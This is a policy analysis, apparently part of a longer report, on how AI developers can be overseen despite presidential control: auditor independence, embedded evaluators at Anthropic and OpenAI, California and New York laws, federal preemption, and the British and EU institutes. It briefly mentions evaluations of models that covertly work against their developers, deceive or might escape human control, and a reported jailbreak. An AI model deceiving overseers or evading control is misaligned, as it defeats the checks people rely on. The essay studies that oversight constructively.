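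In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, tries to avoid this problem by separating measuring from deciding. Accredited private testers would assess what a model can do and how dangerous it is, using standards set by Congress or by regulators, and report to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Elected and accountable officials would decide what level of danger was acceptable and when to fine a company or halt a model. If the findings were public, Congress and the states could act on them even when the White House preferred not to.

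The separation is sensible, but CAISI is a weak choice to receive the findings. Freedman expects the center to publish what it learns, but officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports three weeks before the *Slaughter* ruling. Private testers would need a right to publish directly. Without one, a single office could still keep their findings from everyone else.

Measuring also involves political choices, such as whether to test for help with biological weapons, political bias or both. Freedman writes that a tester that loses its independence will lose its accreditation, but under his plan an official who answers to the president would probably decide when that has happened.

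### When companies choose their own auditors

Private auditing has a poor record where companies choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories with the state's pollution regulator, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

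The experimenters chose about half of the factories at random and randomly assigned an auditor to each. They paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accurate readings. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories responded by cutting pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the main changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

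Credit ratings failed on a far larger scale. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could go to another agency if they disliked one's view. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Conflicts of interest contributed to the failure, but the agencies also badly misjudged the housing market. Because financial regulations relied on ratings, investors had reason to want a high rating even if they doubted it. An AI law that protected audited companies from lawsuits could create a similar demand for favorable audits.

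On this evidence, Illinois chose the worse system. Its ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning shares in a developer, but an auditor that wants the developer to renew its contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Legislators could instead charge developers a fee, pay auditors from the pooled fees, and assign auditors to developers by lottery.

Random assignment of auditors and repeat checks of their work would be harder to use for AI than for factories. Only a few organizations can test frontier models, so a developer might draw the same auditor every second or third year and have plenty of time to win it over. Results would also be harder to check. A second team can measure a chimney's actual emissions, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape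 human control. Two honest teams could therefore disagree about that risk. Repeat checks would work better on narrower matters, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised.

The lottery would also depend on the official who runs it. Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate readings, but an official who opposed AI audits could underfund the pool or keep good auditors off the list. A statute could reduce that risk by fixing the fee and requiring the pool to admit every organization that meets published criteria.

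### What a hostile president could still do

Under a federal scheme, a presidential appointee could threaten to revoke an auditor's license. The government has already put similar pressure on the accreditors of American universities. These accreditors are private, but students can get federal aid only at universities whose accreditor the government recognizes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his education secretary to act against accreditors with diversity requirements he considered unlawful, if necessary by ending their recognition. In June the Education Department told Columbia University's accreditor that Columbia no longer appeared to meet the accreditor's standards, and within weeks the accreditor formally warned Columbia.

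The president's supporters could reply that accreditors had used government-backed power to impose policies voters never approved. People could make the same complaint about AI auditors who all expected a catastrophe. Either way, being private didn't keep the accreditors out of politics, because they needed the government's recognition.

A license is still more secure than a commissioner's job is now. Federal law generally requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before revoking the license, except in cases of willful misconduct or urgent public need. Congress could also list the permitted reasons for revocation and provide a quick appeal to a court.

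An appointee might capture auditors more effectively by rewriting their standards than by revoking their licenses, because the auditors could stay in business and report honestly that every model had passed. The appointee could drop tests for dangerous abilities and add tests for political bias. NIST made a similar change to its research agreements in 2025. Writing a few compulsory tests into the statute would leave an appointee less room to do this.

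A president could also ignore the findings. A reader of Freedman's essay pointed out that the Commerce Department pulled two models in June over a single reported jailbreak, and would not have waited for auditors to agree. The reader asked what would make an administration honor a finding it disliked. Probably nothing would if the president had lawful discretion, but a published finding could help a state attorney general bring a case, or help a company show a judge that the government's stated reason was false.

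An administration might block auditors' access to a model without changing their licenses. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic made no exception for foreign nationals testing the models for safety. A similar order could remove much of an audit team, since many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens.

The Illinois and Connecticut schemes avoid some of these dangers because no federal official licenses the auditors or sets the standards. Illinois doesn't license auditors at all, so even state officials have no license to revoke. These features leave Illinois's auditors dependent on developers, but they also make the auditors hard for a hostile government to control.

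### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access before any American law required it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require it to redact certain sensitive information.

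METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review which found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

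METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

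Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report on November 27. Replying for the company, White (2026) declined to give the committee the unredacted version or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR says Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and legislators have to trust METR on how strong the evidence for that is.

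OpenAI's program is more restricted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, named four assessors. The table takes Transluce's terms from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the other three assessors' terms from quotations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
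|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks without payment; OpenAI approves the staff, may request redactions, and bars publication of results on models used only inside the company |
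| Goodfire | What happens inside models as OpenAI trains them | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious limit, because the public knows least about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see them. Apollo's staff also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

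Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety program falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but it could delay publication of other findings until the company has replaced the model.

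None of these arrangements is as compromised as Gujarat's old system. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and an evaluator can depend on access much as an auditor depends on fees. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, that its need for good relations with them had affected some of its choices about redactions and wording.

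In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the pseudonymous writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR's staff are socially too close to Anthropic's and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR's published disagreements are some evidence against the first charge. The second is correct, and it matters for presidential control because the White House can pressure the company that gives METR access, even though it can't fire METR's staff. A developer that needs export licenses and federal contracts might quietly end an evaluator's access if officials asked it to.

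A legal right of access would make that harder. From January 2028, a year before the next president takes office, Illinois will require large developers to open their records to an auditor, whether or not the federal government approves. Illinois could improve this requirement by letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor.

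## States, Britain and the European Union

Illinois can require audits without the president's approval because a state enforces its own laws through its own officials. California and New York have passed broader laws on frontier developers, and Britain and the European Union each have a body that examines American models. No US president can appoint anyone to these bodies or repeal their rules. But the developers are mostly American companies, which gives a president several indirect ways to weaken this oversight.

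### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties:

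- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk
- publish a report on each new frontier model before offering it to others
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents to the same office

The law also protects employees who report dangers. A company writes its own framework but must follow it. The assessments cover models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

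New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had agreed to amend it, and the final version, signed in March 2026, follows California's law much more closely.

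| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who administers it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to write further rules | Limited | Broad |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
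| Who can sue the developer | State attorney general | State attorney general |

Neither law lets the state stop a model's release. The most important difference is that New York's law gives a new office the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That power lets the state keep up with the technology, but a governor who opposed the law could use the same power to weaken it.

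Enforcement is harder for one politician to capture because voters in both states elect the attorney general separately from the governor. In November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump set out his objections to state AI laws in Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that fifty sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, that some states force "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he told federal agencies to attack the laws in other ways:

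- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
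- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that displaced conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its own statute overrides state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs".

Trump also asked two advisers to draft a law overriding state rules. He told them to exempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data center issues, and a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft law, so the task force can still sue over a child safety law if it thinks it can win.

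Much of the plan depends on the Commerce Department's list, which was due by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission's deadline starts only when Commerce publishes the list, and the broadband condition can't apply to any state until then.

The funding threat is also legally doubtful. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected the plan to face legal hurdles. The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear and related to the grants' purpose, and Congress created the broadband program to build networks.

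The amounts are too small to sway the largest states. California's whole broadband allocation was about $1.9 billion, less than 1 percent of one year's state budget, and only part of it is at stake. West Virginia, with fewer than two million people, was due about $1.2 billion. The threat is therefore more likely to deter small states from copying California than to change California's own policy.

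### Suits over Colorado's and Minnesota's laws

The first federal challenge to a state AI law was against a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to guard against bias when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

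No court ruled on that argument. Within days xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. A magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On May 14 Colorado replaced the law with a version that McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes as significantly scaled back.

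The lawsuit was not the only cause of this. Governor Jared Polis had misgivings when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it. But the suit came about two months before the law was due to take effect, when lawmakers had to decide quickly whether to defend it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggested that the government might be starting to preempt state laws through litigation after failing to do so through Congress.

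In August the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering an injunction, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Because people have used these tools on schoolchildren, the ban resembles the child safety laws that Trump told his advisers to spare.

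The government appears not to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December. Its argument against Colorado would not work well against either law, since neither is about discrimination. An argument based on interstate commerce would also be difficult. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

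The First Amendment is probably the best ground for challenging California's SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. A company could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it publish opinions on a contested subject, the risk of an AI catastrophe. California could answer that SB 53 mainly requires facts about the company's own safety procedures, and courts are more willing to let governments require factual disclosures.

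In November the Justice Department created another AI task force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement and serve as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The department may therefore investigate AI companies while also helping them fight the states.

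### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

On July 1, 2026, two days after the Supreme Court let presidents fire FTC commissioners at will, the agency proposed the statement Trump had ordered. Both remaining commissioners voted for it.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies lead customers to expect that a model will try to do what they ask as accurately as it can. A company that secretly steers the model toward some other goal therefore deceives them, and Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. Unintentional errors don't count as deception. If a state law requires such steering, federal law overrides it to that extent. The commission's main example is Colorado's law, including the revised version.

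The last step is the weakest, because the commission accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them prominently what its model is meant to do. A company could then obey Colorado's law and tell its customers so, and the two laws wouldn't conflict. The commission might reply, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that such laws push companies toward changes that are hard to disclose fully.

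Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, adds that courts usually presume Congress did not mean to displace state consumer protection laws. He cites a Supreme Court ruling that an agency's opinion on preemption carries no special weight unless Congress has given the agency power to decide the matter. The commission's past practice also weighs against preemption, since its rule on business opportunities leaves in place state laws that give people equal or greater protection.

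EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that letting the commission judge which AI answers are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. It also fears that officials could use such a vague standard to put improper pressure on developers.

Branch treats the statement as an early sign of what the *Slaughter* ruling will do to the commission. But Trump had requested the statement more than six months before the ruling, and had already fired the commission's two Democrats. The ruling confirmed the control he already had in practice. Branch is more persuasive about later presidents, since a progressive commission could use the same theory to override state laws it considered too weak.

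The statement appears to have still been a proposal in early December. It poses little threat to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the safety frameworks and incident reports those laws require don't change a model's outputs.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress could displace these laws far more reliably than an agency could, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Sponsors of preemption bills have since tried to make preemption more acceptable by pairing it with federal duties.

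The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September, which would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models.

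| Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Displaces laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bars states from passing laws on the same subjects |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Wording on state laws to be rewritten |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Lets states adopt stronger protections |

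There is a good case for one national rule. A company usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for the whole country. People in Ohio can't vote in California's elections, but they would bear some of the harm if California slowed a useful model. Frontier AI also raises questions of national security, and state officials lack the intelligence reports and classified tests that would help them interpret an incident. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework at once, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Their request for federal rules does not mean that they agree to give up state ones.

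Trump's argument about start-ups is weaker here, because a company with $500 million in revenue is not a start-up in the usual sense. The state laws also differ less than his order implies. New York rewrote its law to match much of California's, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. Differences between states matter more for laws on hiring or chatbots, which affect many more companies.

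The main objection to a national rule is that one hostile administration could disable it. For example, Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act, and a later under secretary could refuse to license any verification organizations. If the federal law were a floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, California and New York would keep collecting reports and could pass stronger laws. If it were a ceiling, states could not fill the gap.

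A time limit helps somewhat. A three-year ban signed in early 2027 would end in early 2030, a year into the next presidency. It might be better to displace state laws only while the matching federal duty is actually in force. If the federal government licensed no verifiers, a state could require its own. Congress should write that condition into the statute and not leave it to a federal official's permission. California long had federal permission to set stricter car pollution standards, but in June 2025 Trump signed resolutions canceling several of its waivers.

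States can also sue AI companies under older laws that don't mention AI. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they accused it of violating laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. A ban on state "AI laws" might not block these suits, depending on its wording. But such suits usually come after the harm, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework applies beforehand.

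### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute has no more legal protection than its American counterpart. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the institute that November. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament created it, and it can't force a developer to hand over a model.

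It does have much more money, about £66 million a year, which lets it employ its own specialists and build its own tests.

Labour defeated the Conservatives in July 2024. That August the new government canceled £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised for computing, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it later revived, but it kept the institute its predecessor had set up. Labour had also promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and ministers talked of giving the institute a basis in law, but no such law appears to have passed.

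The institute probably survived because both parties supported it. Labour wanted to go further than the Conservatives, so the handover didn't show whether the institute would survive under a government that thought testing was pointless. A statute would protect the institute less than a similar one would protect an American agency, because a British government with a majority can usually repeal a law it dislikes. A statute would be more useful for requiring developers to give the institute access.

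In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced that it would not focus on bias or free speech, and gave it a new team on criminal uses of AI. Days earlier, Vice President Vance had mocked worries about safety at a summit in Paris, where Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. Critics suspected that Britain was trying to please Trump. The timing supports that suspicion, but the new name changed the institute's work less than the American renaming changed its counterpart's. The British institute had always worked mainly on dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start. In July 2025 it also launched a £15 million fund for safety research on keeping AI under human control.

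In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI, the American center, published a joint evaluation of China's Kimi K3, at a time when CAISI was otherwise mostly silent. Joint evaluations are harder to suppress, because a White House that wanted to hide the result would need the British government's cooperation or an agreement that let it forbid publication.

The partnership has also survived a trade dispute. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement that promised closer cooperation between the institutes. Washington suspended it that December over unrelated trade complaints, but the institutes were still working together seven months later. Officials may have found the joint tests too useful to stop.

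### The EU's AI Office

Unlike Britain, which relies on goodwill, the European Union regulates AI by law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that offers models in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

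The office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through experts it appoints, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum for a single violation in California.

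The AI Office is not independent of politicians. It belongs to the Commission's department for digital policy, and the 27 commissioners, one from each member country, are formally responsible for its decisions. Its first director, Lucilla Sioli, is a career Commission official. No American can dismiss any of them, but the Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU. When a president threatens tariffs over a fine on an American company, the same people must decide on the fine and deal with the tariffs. An agency with no role in trade would be harder to pressure this way.

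The Trump administration has made such threats openly. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November Commerce Secretary Lutnick told European ministers that looser digital rules could help them get lower tariffs on steel. The next month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner and leading supporter of the bloc's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's broadest tariffs didn't authorize them. Other trade laws still let a president retaliate, though usually after an investigation or within limits.

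In November 2025, days before Lutnick's visit, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. American pressure may have contributed, but dozens of European companies had also asked for a pause, and the technical standards weren't ready. The proposal left the main duties on frontier developers in place and would have given the AI Office more systems to supervise.

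Changing the act takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments, so a president who wanted it repealed would have to persuade many people. Persuading the Commission not to open an investigation would be easier, and outsiders might never learn why it didn't open one.

### What a US president can reach

| Presidential action | State laws | British institute | EU AI Office |
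|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Can delay or block a law | No direct effect | No direct effect; EU courts review its decisions |
| Funding conditions | Can deter states that need the money, if courts allow them | None; Britain pays | None; the EU pays |
| Trade threats | Little direct effect | Can influence ministers, who could redirect it | Can discourage enforcement; can't change the act |
| Limits on model access | Little effect on published frameworks and incident reports | Could end its tests of American models | Could block an evaluation, though the company might face EU penalties |
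| A new act of Congress | Can displace them | Can't change its mandate | Can't change its powers |

Limits on model access are the most serious threat to the two foreign bodies. An administration could use a letter like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June to stop the British institute from testing a model, even if the developer wanted the test and ministers were willing to pay for it. The legal theory behind the letter is weak, but a foreign government would have trouble getting an American court to rule on it before the next model came out. A quiet request to the company might be enough, since British law gives the institute no right to demand access.

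If the EU insisted on its legal right to examine a model, and American law forbade the developer to show it to European officials, the developer would probably withdraw the model from Europe. The AI Office would lose the chance to examine the model, and Europeans would lose the use of it. The developer would also lose a large market, and that prospect is the EU's best protection. A president who wanted American AI to dominate the world would be reluctant to give up several hundred million customers just to prevent a test.

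State laws depend less on access to models because they require developers to produce documents. California can read a company's safety framework without running the model, but it can't tell from the framework whether the model is safe. For that, it needs an auditor, a federal tester or a foreign institute that has examined the model.
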